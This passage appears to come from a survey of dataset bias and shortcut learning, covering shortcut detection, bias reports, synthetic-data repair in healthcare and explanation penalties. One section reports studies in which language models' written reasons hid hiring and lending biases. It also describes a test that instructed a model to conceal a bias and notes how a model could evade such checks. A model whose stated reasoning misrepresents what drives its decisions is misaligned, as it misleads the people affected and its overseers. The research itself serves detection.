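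If the probability of "contradiction" falls from 0.80 to 0.65, Δp is −0.15. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if the average fall is statistically significant and larger than 0.03.

Ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The rewriting test confirmed nine of them for BERT, a widely used language model, and six for its successor RoBERTa. In one pattern, the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no". Its odds ratio of 10 would have made it a priority for an auditor who relied on the correlation alone, but the rewriting test did not confirm it for either model.

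As a control, the researchers ran the search on film reviews, where words such as "terrific" legitimately predict a positive label. They could test 13 patterns across two datasets and confirmed none as shortcuts. This suggests that the test does not flag legitimate words as shortcuts, at least for the single BERT model they tried.

The search also found patterns that matter for fairness. In a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, six of the ten patterns it found contained words for demographic groups. These patterns covered six of the eight groups the dataset's creators had recorded, missing "male" and "female". By comparison, the ten single words most closely linked to a label were all insults and covered none of the groups.

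An audit of the rewriting test found that six of 100 accepted rewrites had changed the correct answer. The rewrites also often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each pattern. The search will also miss shortcuts based on tone or topic, which are hard to express in a line of code.

### Written bias reports and the people who read them

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that looks for bias in an image classifier without using the classifier's training data. A language model fills in the gaps in a description, "a picture of a ... with ... and ...", and an image generator draws the result. The system adjusts the words until the classifier strongly recognises a chosen class. A chatbot then captions 50 of these images, and a second instance of the same chatbot reads the captions and writes a report on possible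 bias.

The researchers tested it on classifiers that distinguish people in their twenties from people in their fifties. They trained one classifier on balanced data and another on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. DEXTER's reports reached these conclusions:

| Training data | Age group | Verdict | Possible biases named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many men | 20–29 | May be biased | Skin tone, idealised facial features, a slight focus on men |
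| Too many women | 50–59 | Biased | Youthful looks, lighter skin, mostly women, serious expressions |
| Balanced | 20–29 | Not significantly biased | None |
| Balanced | 50–59 | Not inherently biased | Serious or neutral expressions |

All four verdicts are broadly right, and both reports on the biased classifier mention gender. But they also list several biases that nobody planted, and the first report lists gender last. A developer who followed that report might start by collecting more photographs of people with different skin tones. The chatbot was told to describe people's ethnicity and age in the captions, which may have encouraged these extra findings. The image generator's tendencies could also affect which faces appear.

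Carnemolla and colleagues checked whether the reports describe what a classifier responds to. For 30 classes of everyday images, they took the most prominent visual cue from each report and added it to the image generator's prompt. The share of generated images that the classifier assigned to the intended class rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed the same for seven and fell for three. Extra detail alone does not seem to explain the gain, because descriptions written by ChatGPT lowered the share to 59.9% in a separate comparison. The test shows that most cues matter to the classifier, but not that they are spurious, because a valid cue such as a tiger's stripes would also pass.

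The researchers also asked 100 online workers to rate the four reports from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 3.88 to 4.20, and the highest went to the report that put gender last and called the focus on men "slight". However, the workers learned from the questions whether the training data contained a gender bias, and were asked whether the report identified its presence or absence accurately. They were therefore checking the reports against a known answer, which is much easier than discovering a bias.

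Nobody has shown that people find more biases with these systems than without them. In the audio, text and shortcut-group studies, the researchers interpreted the results themselves, and they usually knew which biases to expect.

### Biases missing from a language model's reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and this text, called a chain of thought, appears to explain the answer. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether the chain of thought reveals bias in hiring. They gave models résumés that were identical except for names suggesting different races or genders, and told the models not to discriminate.

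In a simple version of the task, the models showed little bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasons sounded neutral and did not reveal the bias.

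Removing names did not eliminate the bias. The researchers added a line to anonymous résumés about belonging to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory), and this was enough to bias the models' decisions. Colleges also differ in other ways, such as prestige, so the researchers looked inside the models for evidence that race was responsible. Using separate examples, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished Black from white people. Neutralising this pattern considerably reduced the bias linked to the colleges, which suggests that the models were using college as a proxy for race.

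Karvonen and Marks chose which biases to test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automate that choice. In their method, a language model reads 30 applications and suggests features that might affect the decision. It then writes two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The size of the bias is the difference in acceptance rates:

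Δ = acceptance rate with the feature − acceptance rate without it

The method reports a hidden bias if the difference is statistically significant and the model cites the feature in at most 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

The researchers applied this search to seven models from 2025, using hiring, loan and university admission decisions. It found the gender and race biases that Karvonen and Marks had reported in hiring, and others that people had not thought to test. One model favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job did not require it, and two favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. For one pair of applications that differed only in a sentence about religion, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one and an acceptable risk in the other.

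To measure how well the search works, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain features. They told it to hide this in its reasoning in half of the 80 tests and to state it openly in the other half. The search detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, identifying the direction correctly each time, and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. This is a strong result, but a bias that comes from an explicit instruction may be easier to detect than one learned from data. The effects in ordinary use were small, and the 95% confidence intervals for about a third of the reported biases included zero.

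Neither study traces the biases to training data, so they may not be dataset bias. Some may not be unfair either, because Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any consistent effect on decisions and leave the user to judge whether the feature behind it is legitimate.

The method also counts a feature as a stated reason when a model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, sometimes calling them irrelevant to a loan, so the search excluded many of its possible biases. A model could therefore write that it had ignored an applicant's ethnicity, let ethnicity affect the decision anyway, and avoid detection.

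## Repairing under-representation with generated data

When a chart or a search shows that a group has too few examples, a common response is to add synthetic records, which a program generates from the real ones. These records are easy to produce, but they can contain errors that only someone who knows the field would notice. Researchers have therefore tested whether healthcare workers can use explanations of the data to guide the repair.

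### Options for a thin group

| Action | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Collect more data | Money, time and access to people in the group |
| Give existing records more weight | A record of who belongs to the group, and enough real examples |
| Copy existing records (oversampling) | The same |
| Generate synthetic records | Enough real examples to learn from, and a way to check the results |
| Restrict the model's use | A way to recognise the cases it should not handle |

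Shahbazi and colleagues advise having a domain expert first check whether a gap matters, because some missing combinations are impossible, such as a ten-year-old with 20 years of work experience.

Collecting more data is the best repair where possible, because it adds information about people who were not in the dataset. Choosing records and sources carefully can reduce the cost. If a dataset has too few unmarried women and too few Asian women, each record of an unmarried Asian woman helps fill both gaps. Suppose one source charges 2 per record and 20% of its records describe women, while another charges 3 and 40% of its records do. A record of a woman costs 2/0.2 = 10 on average from the first source and 3/0.4 = 7.5 from the second, so the second is cheaper for this purpose despite its higher price per record. If a group is rare for historical reasons, however, there may be no source with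 enough records.

Reweighting makes each record from a small group count for more during training. Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, use this formula:

weight(g) = N / (k × n(g))

Here N is the total number of records, k is the number of groups and n(g) is the size of group g. In a dataset of 900 white and 100 Black patients, each white patient gets a weight of 0.56 and each Black patient a weight of 5. The two groups then have equal total weight, but an error in a Black patient's record has nine times the effect of one in a white patient's.

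Oversampling has the same aim but copies records, and a model may memorise the copies. SMOTE, an older way of generating data, avoids exact copies by creating records that lie between similar real ones. CTGAN, a newer method, trains two neural networks against each other, one to generate records and the other to distinguish them from real ones.

If none of these repairs is possible, developers can document the dataset's gaps or have the software warn users when a case resembles few training examples. The user then has to decide whether to rely on the prediction.

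Kumar and Rose used simulated datasets with two groups to compare the four repairs that need no new data. When the features predicted the outcome in the same way in both groups, all four only added noise. When the relationship differed between groups, reweighting, oversampling and SMOTE improved the AUC for the under-represented group, but CTGAN had much less effect. A small group may therefore need no repair if a model can learn the same relationship from the other group's data.

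### How generated records go wrong

A generator can produce records that contradict themselves. Bhattacharya and colleagues give the example of a patient recorded as obese with a body mass index below 18, which is underweight. *Evaluating quality in synthetic data generation for large tabular health datasets* (2026) tested seven generators on a cancer registry that gives each patient a full diagnosis code and a shortened version of it. All seven produced records in which the two codes did not match, and CTGAN did so in 46% of its records.

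Software can check records against known rules. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (2025) gives the example that a patient's lowest blood pressure cannot be higher than the highest. But someone has to know the rules, and correcting one value can break another rule, as *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (2026) points out. Synthetic data can break such rules even when it closely matches the overall distribution of the real data.

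Generators also learn the biases in the real data. If doctors have often missed a disease in women, many synthetic women with its symptoms will lack the diagnosis too. Some generators even make an imbalance worse. In *SynthCraft*, Callender, Boyd and colleagues (2026) used four generators to imitate a US health survey. In the data from one of them, PATE-GAN, the share of white people rose from 60.5% to 88.1%, while the share of Black people fell from 10.4% to 3.1%. PATE-GAN protects privacy by limiting the influence of any one person's record, which probably makes small groups harder to reproduce.

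Salarian, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MedEqualizer*, measure such changes with the log disparity:

log disparity = log(share in synthetic data / share in real data)

A value of zero means the share has not changed. With natural logarithms, the PATE-GAN figures give 0.38 for white people and −1.2 for Black people. Salarian and colleagues also found large disparities in synthetic intensive-care data, and reduced them by adding records to the groups that had few before generating the full dataset.

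Even plausible synthetic records add no independent information about the population, because they are all generated from the same real people's data. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (2026) makes this point and finds that augmentation works worse when the imbalance is extreme. *Synthetic minority data is redundant or invalid* (2026) argues more strongly against generating records of rare outcomes, such as an uncommon disease. If patients with the disease have different measurements from healthy people, a model can already separate the two groups, so synthetic patients are unnecessary. But when the groups look alike, most people with those measurements are healthy, so a synthetic record labelled as diseased is often wrong. Checking this requires real data that was not used to train the generator.

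Results in practice are mixed. Callender and colleagues used four generators to add synthetic records until every ethnic group in the survey was the same size, then trained models to identify people who had had a heart attack. The AUC fell overall and within subgroups with every generator. However, the original model already worked about equally well for each group, so there was little disparity to repair.

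The results for medical images are more encouraging. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* (2025), training chest X-ray models on synthetic images before real ones reduced the gap in missed diagnoses between groups by an average of 19.3%. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) added 40,000 synthetic images to real datasets of different sizes. The added images improved average performance and performance for the worst-served group when there were at least 40,000 real images. They made the classifier worse when there were only 500, so synthetic data may help least where real data are scarcest.

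### Explaining the data or the model

In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) tested which explanations help healthcare workers improve a model by changing its training data. The 70 participants had experience of caring for people with diabetes, and 63 were under 30. The model predicted diabetes with 80% accuracy from the records of 768 Pima Indian women. These records contained extreme values and suspiciously many zeros.

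One group saw explanations of the data, including each variable's distribution, a list of unusual values and a quality score. A second group saw explanations of the model, consisting of a feature-importance chart and the main rules for predicting diabetes. A third group saw both. All the explanations were global, meaning they described the whole dataset or model rather than a single prediction.

Participants had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. They could remove variables or limit their range by hand, or have the software correct problems such as outliers automatically.

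| | Data explanations | Model explanations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 25 | 27 | 18 |
| Participants who raised accuracy | 59.25% | 40% | 88.8% |
| Manual attempts that raised accuracy | 64% | 46% | 75% |
| Automatic attempts that raised accuracy | 43% | 34% | 59% |

The group with both kinds of explanation had significantly higher accuracy than either of the others. The other two groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.102), although the figures were consistently better for explanations of the data. The paper also contains an error, because no whole number of people is 59.25% of 25 or 40% of 27. The two group sizes are probably swapped, since the percentages fit 16 of 27 and 10 of 25.

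Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers suggest why explanations of the data were more useful. More than half found explanations of the model insufficient or hard to act on. They already had their own views on which variables matter in diabetes, and they could not tell from a feature-importance chart what to change. One person who had seen only explanations of the model noticed that its accuracy had risen but could not understand why. Another, who saw the extreme values and zeros in the data, thought that "maybe it's not the patients, but instead, there's something wrong in the system", a problem users can act on by removing the faulty values. The combination may have worked best because the data explanations showed problems and the model explanations showed which ones were likely to affect predictions.

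The combined group may have done better partly because of who finished. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who did not complete every question and task. If the three groups started with about 31 people each, the combined group lost about 13 and the others only 4 to 6. Participants rated the combined display as the most demanding, so those who persisted with it may have been more capable or more motivated.

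The study had no group without explanations, so it shows only which explanations worked better. It also rewarded overall accuracy, which people can sometimes raise by making the model worse for a small group. The paper gives the example of excluding patients over 80 from the training data, which might make the model more accurate on average but less reliable for the oldest patients.

### A tool for adding patients

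The same research group then addressed representation bias in *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024). They developed a mock-up of a repair tool with five healthcare experts in Slovenia, in individual sessions of about half an hour. All five were keen to help with repairs, and most wanted to explore a variable and set limits on the new data in the same view. This exploratory study shaped the tool's design but did not test it, because nobody repaired a dataset.

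The 2025 study, *Explanatory Debiasing*, tested a working version. Its model predicted type 2 diabetes with 93% accuracy from 17 variables, such as age, blood sugar, cholesterol and smoking, and the dataset contained 4,303 patient records. The repair had five stages:

1. In the data explorer, participants looked at how many patients fell into each segment of a variable, such as an age range, and how accurate the model was for them. The tool listed the segments with especially low representation or accuracy.
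2. They chose which segments to expand, set limits on the values and specified how many records they wanted. The tool warned them if they asked for far more records than a very small segment could support.
3. CTGAN generated the records.
4. Participants inspected the results, which came with the existing model's prediction and confidence for each record. They could edit values to see how the prediction changed, or delete records that made no sense.
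5. Before retraining, the tool warned them that their own choices might have introduced bias. They could then go ahead, undo their changes or start again.

Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited 35 healthcare experts online: 12 physicians, 12 caregivers (mostly nurses) and 11 others, such as paramedics and medical researchers. A questionnaire tested their knowledge of diabetes, but the researchers did not check professional licences themselves. Participants watched tutorial videos about representation bias and the tool, then had up to 30 minutes for the repair and could retrain the model as often as they liked.

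### What the experts achieved

Of the 35 participants, 31 improved both the representation rate and coverage, by about 4% and 6% on average. The other four left both scores unchanged. Twenty-four participants raised the model's accuracy, by an average of 2.1%, and nobody lowered it.

The better representation scores are weak evidence that the repair worked, because adding almost any records to a small group raises them. In the earlier example of 900 patients, copying each of the 150 moderate cases once would raise their representation rate from 0.3 to 0.6 and meet the minimum for coverage without adding any new patients.

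Accuracy is a better test, but participants were told not to reduce it, and they could see its value and undo a change that lowered it. These conditions partly explain why nobody made the model less accurate.

The researchers also ran an automated search that used the same generator and chose settings to maximise the two representation scores. It reached 93.8% accuracy. They report that participants' average was 1.3% higher, but this figure seems to describe only the 24 who improved the model. Those people reached about 95%, while the other 11 stayed at 93%, so the average for everyone was roughly:

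(24 × 95 + 11 × 93) / 35 ≈ 94.4%

The experts as a whole were therefore about 0.6 percentage points ahead of the search, and 11 of them finished behind it.

The comparison does not show that participants beat the automated search because of their expertise. They could edit and delete bad records, and the search apparently could not. Laypeople with the same controls, or software with a list of medical rules, might also have beaten it. Bhattacharya and colleagues do not report the search's representation scores, so it is unclear whether people repaired the imbalance any better than the search did.

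The edits offer some evidence that medical knowledge helped. Participants who raised accuracy changed diagnostic measures, such as blood sugar, over 28% more than those who did not, although the two groups made a similar number of edits overall. Knowing which values to correct may have mattered more than making many corrections. But this is only a correlation, and accuracy did not differ significantly by profession, experience or understanding of representation bias.

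### Too many records from too few patients

Some participants generated more than 50,000 records. When they requested more records than the selected segments contained, the existing model was less accurate on the new records, and the generated datasets had many outliers and abnormal values. A generator trained on only 20 real patients cannot distinguish general patterns from coincidences. If three of the 20 happen to be smokers with low blood pressure, a set of 2,000 synthetic patients might include 300 such patients. Nobody could check thousands of records properly in half an hour, and participants found the tool's filters inadequate for the largest datasets.

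Low accuracy on the new records does not always mean the records are bad. The existing model learned from very few people in these segments, so it may be wrong about a realistic patient. One participant edited inconsistent records until the estimated scores improved. This was sensible where the values were impossible, but someone who relied on the scores could easily change good records to fit the existing model's mistakes.

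### Why the data-quality score fell

The overall data-quality score fell significantly after the repairs, mainly because the variables became more strongly correlated. This outweighed a drop in the number of outliers. The score covers problems such as outliers, duplicates and correlated variables, but does not measure representation.

Bhattacharya and colleagues think this may be an improvement, in which case the score got worse because the data became more realistic. Many health measures rise and fall together, and participants restored some of these links when they corrected synthetic patients. For example, one participant found records with very low body mass index but very high blood pressure, and explained that patients with low body mass index generally have low blood pressure too.

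This is plausible, but some thin people have high blood pressure. If experts correct every unusual patient to match the typical one, they remove real variation and may create a new gap in the data. Comparing the edited records with real patients from the same groups would show whether this had happened, but the study did not include this comparison.

### Physicians and other staff

Physicians achieved significantly higher representation rates than caregivers and other staff, but coverage and accuracy did not differ significantly. Physicians paid almost equal attention to every type of variable, while caregivers neglected diagnostic measures and other staff neglected lifestyle variables. The researchers attribute this to physicians' broader medical knowledge.

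The scoring may also have favoured the physicians' approach. The overall representation rate covered every variable, so spreading new records widely could raise it more than concentrating on one important gap. Some participants questioned this kind of target. One said it was unrealistic to expect every category to be balanced and wanted to choose the ones that mattered.

People with more than five years' experience of treating diabetes also improved both representation scores more than less experienced colleagues did. So did people who understood representation bias better, but the researchers tested this understanding after the task, so doing well may have taught people about the bias. With only 35 participants, it is also hard to separate the effects of profession, experience and understanding.

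### What the study leaves open

The study does not show that healthcare experts would discover representation bias on their own. The videos had taught participants what it was, the tool pointed out the worst-affected segments, and their task was to raise the two scores. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because every participant saw them. A group with the same editing controls but no data explorer would have helped clarify this.

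The explorer also showed only one variable at a time, which can hide missing combinations. Several participants asked for a way to look up a particular kind of patient or compare variables side by side.

Bhattacharya and colleagues report only overall accuracy after the repair. If a group makes up 2% of the patients, the model could become 10 percentage points less accurate for that group and lose only 0.2 points overall. A small improvement for everyone else would hide the loss. The tool displayed accuracy for each segment, so the researchers could have reported these figures before and after the repair, but they do not.

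### Whether the extra trust was justified

Participants' trust in the system rose by about 7% on average. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest that reducing the bias, understanding it better and having control over the generated data all contributed.

However, they first measured trust after participants had watched the videos about representation bias. The videos may have lowered trust, so some of the later rise may have been a recovery. Participants may also have trusted the system more because they had spent half an hour working on it and had seen its scores improve. A group that used the tool without changing the data would have helped separate these explanations.

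Trust rose most clearly among people with more than five years' experience, but fell among the 15 with the least. The paper's p-values seem to come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a rise. With two-sided tests, the overall increase would still be significant (p ≈ 0.02), but the separate increases for physicians and caregivers would narrowly miss significance, as would the fall among the least experienced, by about the same margin.

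The increase in trust correlated more strongly with how well participants felt they understood representation bias (0.58) than with their scores on a test of it (0.34). Trust also correlated with the representation rate, but poor synthetic records can raise that rate too. Some participants made the model more accurate overall, which is a reason to trust it a little more, but without results for the under-represented patients, there is no good reason to trust it more for them.

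## Repairing a model's reliance on a shortcut

Adding patients from a missing group will not stop a model from relying on hospital tags. Suppose the engineer in the arthritis case sees that heat maps highlight the tag and decides that it has no medical meaning. To act on this, she has to change how the model is trained. She could penalise the model for responding to the tag, edit the images so that the tag no longer predicts arthritis, or give more weight to the images in which the tag is misleading.

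### Penalising an explanation

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, introduced a penalty of the first kind. For each training image, a person supplies a mask, A, with a 1 for every pixel that should not matter and a 0 for the rest. Training then minimises this loss:

L = −Σ y(n,k) log p(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σ log p(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

Here p(n,k) is the probability the model gives to class k for image n, and y(n,k) is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The pixels are x(n,d) and the model's weights are θ(i). The first term is the usual prediction error. The second is large when a slight change to a masked pixel would change the sum of the log probabilities over all classes. The third is a standard term that keeps the weights small.

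A small example represents an X-ray of an arthritic knee with two numbers, joint damage and tag, both equal to 1. A model calculates a score, a × damage + b × tag, and converts it to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−score). One model uses only the tag (a = 0, b = 2.2), and another uses only joint damage (a = 2.2, b = 0). With two classes, the gradient for the tag is b(1 − 2p). In this example, λ₁ is 0.1.

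| | Model that uses the tag | Model that uses the joint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of arthritis | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Prediction error, −log p | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Gradient for the tag | −1.76 | 0 |
| Penalty, 0.1 × gradient² | 0.310 | 0 |
| Total | 0.415 | 0.105 |

The third term is the same for both models. Without the penalty, training has no reason to prefer the joint.

Choosing λ₁ is difficult. Developers normally pick the setting with the best accuracy on validation data, but if those images also have tags, that setting may be no penalty at all. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. If λ₁ is far too high, the model does no better than guessing.

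One test of the penalty used handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly but only 55% of the test images. When masks marked the squares for the penalty, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as for a network trained on digits without squares. Masks for a few images can be enough. In a simpler task with coloured pictures, the penalty needed masks for about 1,000 images (5% of the data), but only 50 when every training batch included some of the images with masks.

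The experimenters had added the squares themselves, so the masks covered them exactly. A hospital tag would also be easy to mask, but a colour cast would not, because the pixels that carry it also show the tissue.

If nobody knows which pixels to mask, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models and penalising each one for using the pixels that earlier models relied on most. A domain expert then chooses the model whose explanations make the most sense. On the digits, the second model had already recovered the lost accuracy.

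### Breaking the correlation in the images

Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021), in *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, edit the images instead. Their main example is a model that detects tennis rackets in photographs. It found 86.6% of the rackets in pictures with people but only 41.2% in pictures without them. When the researchers covered the people in pictures that also contained a racket, the model's answer changed 63% of the time. Once a user has labelled such a pattern as spurious, their method, SPIRE, adds or removes objects until the two no longer go together. They illustrate it with a dataset of 200 images:

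| Contents | Original | After SPIRE | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racket and person | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Racket only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Person only | 10 | 90 | 55 |
| Neither | 90 | 90 | 110 |

At first, 90% of the pictures with a person contain a racket, compared with 10% of those without. SPIRE adds 80 pictures to each of the two small groups, pictures with only a person and pictures with only a racket. It makes 40 of each 80 by removing the other object from pictures with both, and 40 by adding the one needed to pictures with neither. Rackets then appear in half of the pictures with a person and half of those without. An older method, which removes either the racket or the person at random, leaves rackets in 62% of the pictures with a person and 33% of those without.

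Editing pictures can create a new shortcut. Removing an object leaves a grey box, and if the engineer covered people only in pictures with rackets, every grey box would indicate a racket. In this example, SPIRE avoids the problem by editing equal numbers of pictures with and without rackets.

In controlled tests on eight pairs of objects, SPIRE produced more accurate models than five earlier methods, including the Ross penalty, when the correlation was strong. The tests measured accuracy on a balanced mix of pictures, where the shortcut does not help. Most of the earlier methods did not help with negative patterns, such as when a model treats a cat as evidence that there is no tie.

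On a full collection of everyday photographs, SPIRE found 29 patterns and reduced the model's reliance on all of them at the same time, but the gap in detection between pictures with and without the spurious object shrank by only about 14% on average. SPIRE worked much better on a single strong shortcut. In a model that recognised runways by the aeroplanes on them, the corresponding gap shrank by 82%.

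SPIRE normally needs an outline of every object, which few datasets have. Counting objects can miss shortcuts that testing the model would reveal. The model also relied on the presence of people to detect toothbrushes, although people were no more common in pictures with toothbrushes than in the collection as a whole.

### Five repairs compared

Reweighting needs no masks or edited images, but someone must record which images contain the signal. The arthritis data would then have four groups: arthritic knees with and without a tag, and healthy knees with and without one. During training, Group DRO gives more weight to groups on which the model has had larger errors. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the network's last layer, using equal numbers of images from each group.

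*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared these two methods with three based on explanations. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for a direction in the network's internal numbers that represents the spurious signal. P-ClArC removes that direction from every image's numbers, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it, much as the Ross penalty does with pixels. Using a direction lets both methods handle signals such as a colour cast.

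The third method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), generates images that reverse the model's prediction and has a teacher check them. Suppose a bolder watermark makes the model predict "smiling" for a face that is not smiling. The teacher rejects the new prediction, and CFKD adds the image to the training data with the label "not smiling".

The researchers used five image datasets, each with its own spurious signal:

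- small squares to classify by brightness, with background brightness as the signal
- faces to classify as smiling or not, with the boldness of a watermark as the signal
- faces to classify as blond or not, with sex as the signal
- tissue samples to check for breast cancer, with each hospital's colour cast as the signal
- ovarian follicles to classify by maturity, with size as the signal

They made two versions of each of the first four, which gave nine tests in all. Each version had only 1,000 images for training and validation, and its smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images. The accuracy figures below are averages over the nine tests, with the four groups weighted equally.

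| Method | Information supplied | Accuracy | Tests in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | None | 64.7% | – |
| DFR | Correct group labels | 68.8% | 1 |
| Group DRO | Correct group labels | 71.3% | 0 |
| P-ClArC | Correct group labels | 75.2% | 0 |
| RR-ClArC | Correct group labels | 78.9% | 2 |
| CFKD | A teacher's verdict on each generated image | 84.1% | 6 |

CFKD clearly performed best, but its teacher was a model trained on balanced data, which gave it knowledge the other methods did not receive. A human teacher would have had to judge four generated images for each original, or 4,000 for a dataset of 1,000. Bender also helped to develop CFKD.

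DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage. Its developers recommend using images the model has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images. The faulty models already classified most of these correctly, which left little error to learn from. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight.

Correct group labels can also be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender repeated the tests with labels from SpRAy, which clusters attribution maps and had exposed the horse tags. They could not get usable labels for four of the nine tests, including both versions of the hair-colour task. For the other five, they usually had to draw the clusters by hand, knowing which signal they were looking for. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with these labels reduced accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

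Choosing between repaired models was also unreliable, because the smallest groups had only two validation images each. A model that classifies half of a group correctly will get both images right a quarter of the time, so someone who tries dozens of settings will almost certainly find one that looks perfect by luck.

Even CFKD failed on one version of the tissue samples. Average accuracy stayed at 75.4%, and accuracy for the worst-performing group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. The researchers could not work out why, partly because they lacked the expertise to judge whether the generated tissue was realistic.

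### Engineers who correct heat maps

In practice, correcting a model starts with someone deciding that a heat map is wrong and that the error matters. *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with five practitioners who build image models. Four of them found it hard to tell how serious a bad heat map was. One said that a few examples could not establish whether a problem was a real pattern or "merely subtle noise that won't likely happen in the future". Another wanted a measure of how much the detected cases mattered across the dataset. The 63% in the tennis example is such a measure, but someone has to suspect that people in the images are the cause before calculating it.

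The researchers then built DeepFuse, a tool for correcting heat maps, and tested it with 12 developers, half from academia and half from industry. The model classified photographs of people as male or female. In the training data, a third of the pictures of men had a green star in the corner, and none of the pictures of women did. In the validation and test data, all of the pictures of women had a star, and none of the pictures of men did.

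The developers sorted the validation images by whether the heat map looked reasonable. For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse generated a suggested outline, usually around the person, which the developers accepted or redrew. The researchers then retrained the model overnight with a loss that penalized both prediction error and disagreement with the outlines.

| Model | Accuracy | Heat maps judged reasonable |
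|---|---|---|
| Original | 47.6% | 51.8% |
| Ordinary retraining | 79.0% | 79.4% |
| Retraining with corrections (average of 12) | 82.95% | 89.55% |

Ordinary retraining accounts for 31.4 of the 35.4 percentage points gained. Every developer's model beat the one from ordinary retraining, but there was only one such model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 4.0 points is due to chance in training.

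A more serious flaw in the test data is that a model that had learned the opposite shortcut, that a star means a woman, would score 100%. The validation images that the developers corrected had the same pattern, so accuracy on this test cannot show whether the repaired models ignored the star. The better heat maps are some evidence that they did, but improving the maps was a direct goal of retraining. Testing the models on the same pictures without stars would have been more informative.

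Six of the 12 developers also thought that deciding which parts of an image a model should use could be subjective. The star was an easy case because it clearly should not affect the decision.

### Whether the order of examples matters

People usually correct explanations one after another, so early impressions could distort later corrections. A previous study found that people who saw a model succeed early relied on it too much, while those who saw early errors underestimated it. But people in that study could not correct the model's output.

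*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, AAAI 2026) reported two larger experiments with people recruited online. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no real classifier, so the researchers could control the errors.

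In the first experiment, 359 people checked 40 boxes, of which 60% were correct. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for a third it stayed the same. The groups corrected the boxes almost equally well, and their final boxes covered 75% or 76% of the face on average. Their ratings of the classifier's accuracy and trustworthiness did not differ significantly.

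Order had its clearest effect on difficult pictures with a misplaced box. People who had seen most of the errors early kept less of the classifier's box (19% overlap) than the other two groups did (24%).

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the classifier had been updated in between. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group, but everyone saw the same pictures and boxes in the second. In the second session, the groups no longer differed significantly in their agreement with the classifier or their trust in it, and first-session accuracy had only a tiny effect on the quality of their corrections.

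Order therefore seems to be a minor problem, at least for a task like this one. Imprecise corrections could matter more. On difficult pictures in the first experiment, people's boxes covered only 62% of the face, so penalizing a model for using anything outside the box would also have penalized it for using the rest of the face. The heavy blur and the time limit made such errors more likely, and Pesenti and colleagues did not train a model on the corrections to see what harm the errors would do. Everyone also knows what a face looks like, so the experiments do not show whether order affects the harder judgement that Sun's practitioners described, which is whether a strange heat map indicates a real problem.

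### A better map from a model that has not changed

A model can sometimes satisfy a penalty on its explanation without giving up the shortcut. Suppose the arthritis model adds 2.2 to its score when the tag is above half its maximum brightness, and nothing otherwise. Slightly changing the brightness of a fully bright tag doesn't change the score, so the gradient there is zero. The penalty is therefore zero too, and a gradient heat map doesn't highlight the tag. But deleting the tag lowers the predicted probability of arthritis from 0.90 to 0.50.

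Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be close to zero when a model is far from changing its answer. Plumb and colleagues show a heat map of a tennis picture that could suggest the model was not using the person to detect the racket. But when they removed the person, the model missed the racket, and when they removed the racket and left the person, it still reported one. A heat map can therefore look reassuring even when the model relies on a shortcut, but this example does not show how often penalties produce such maps.

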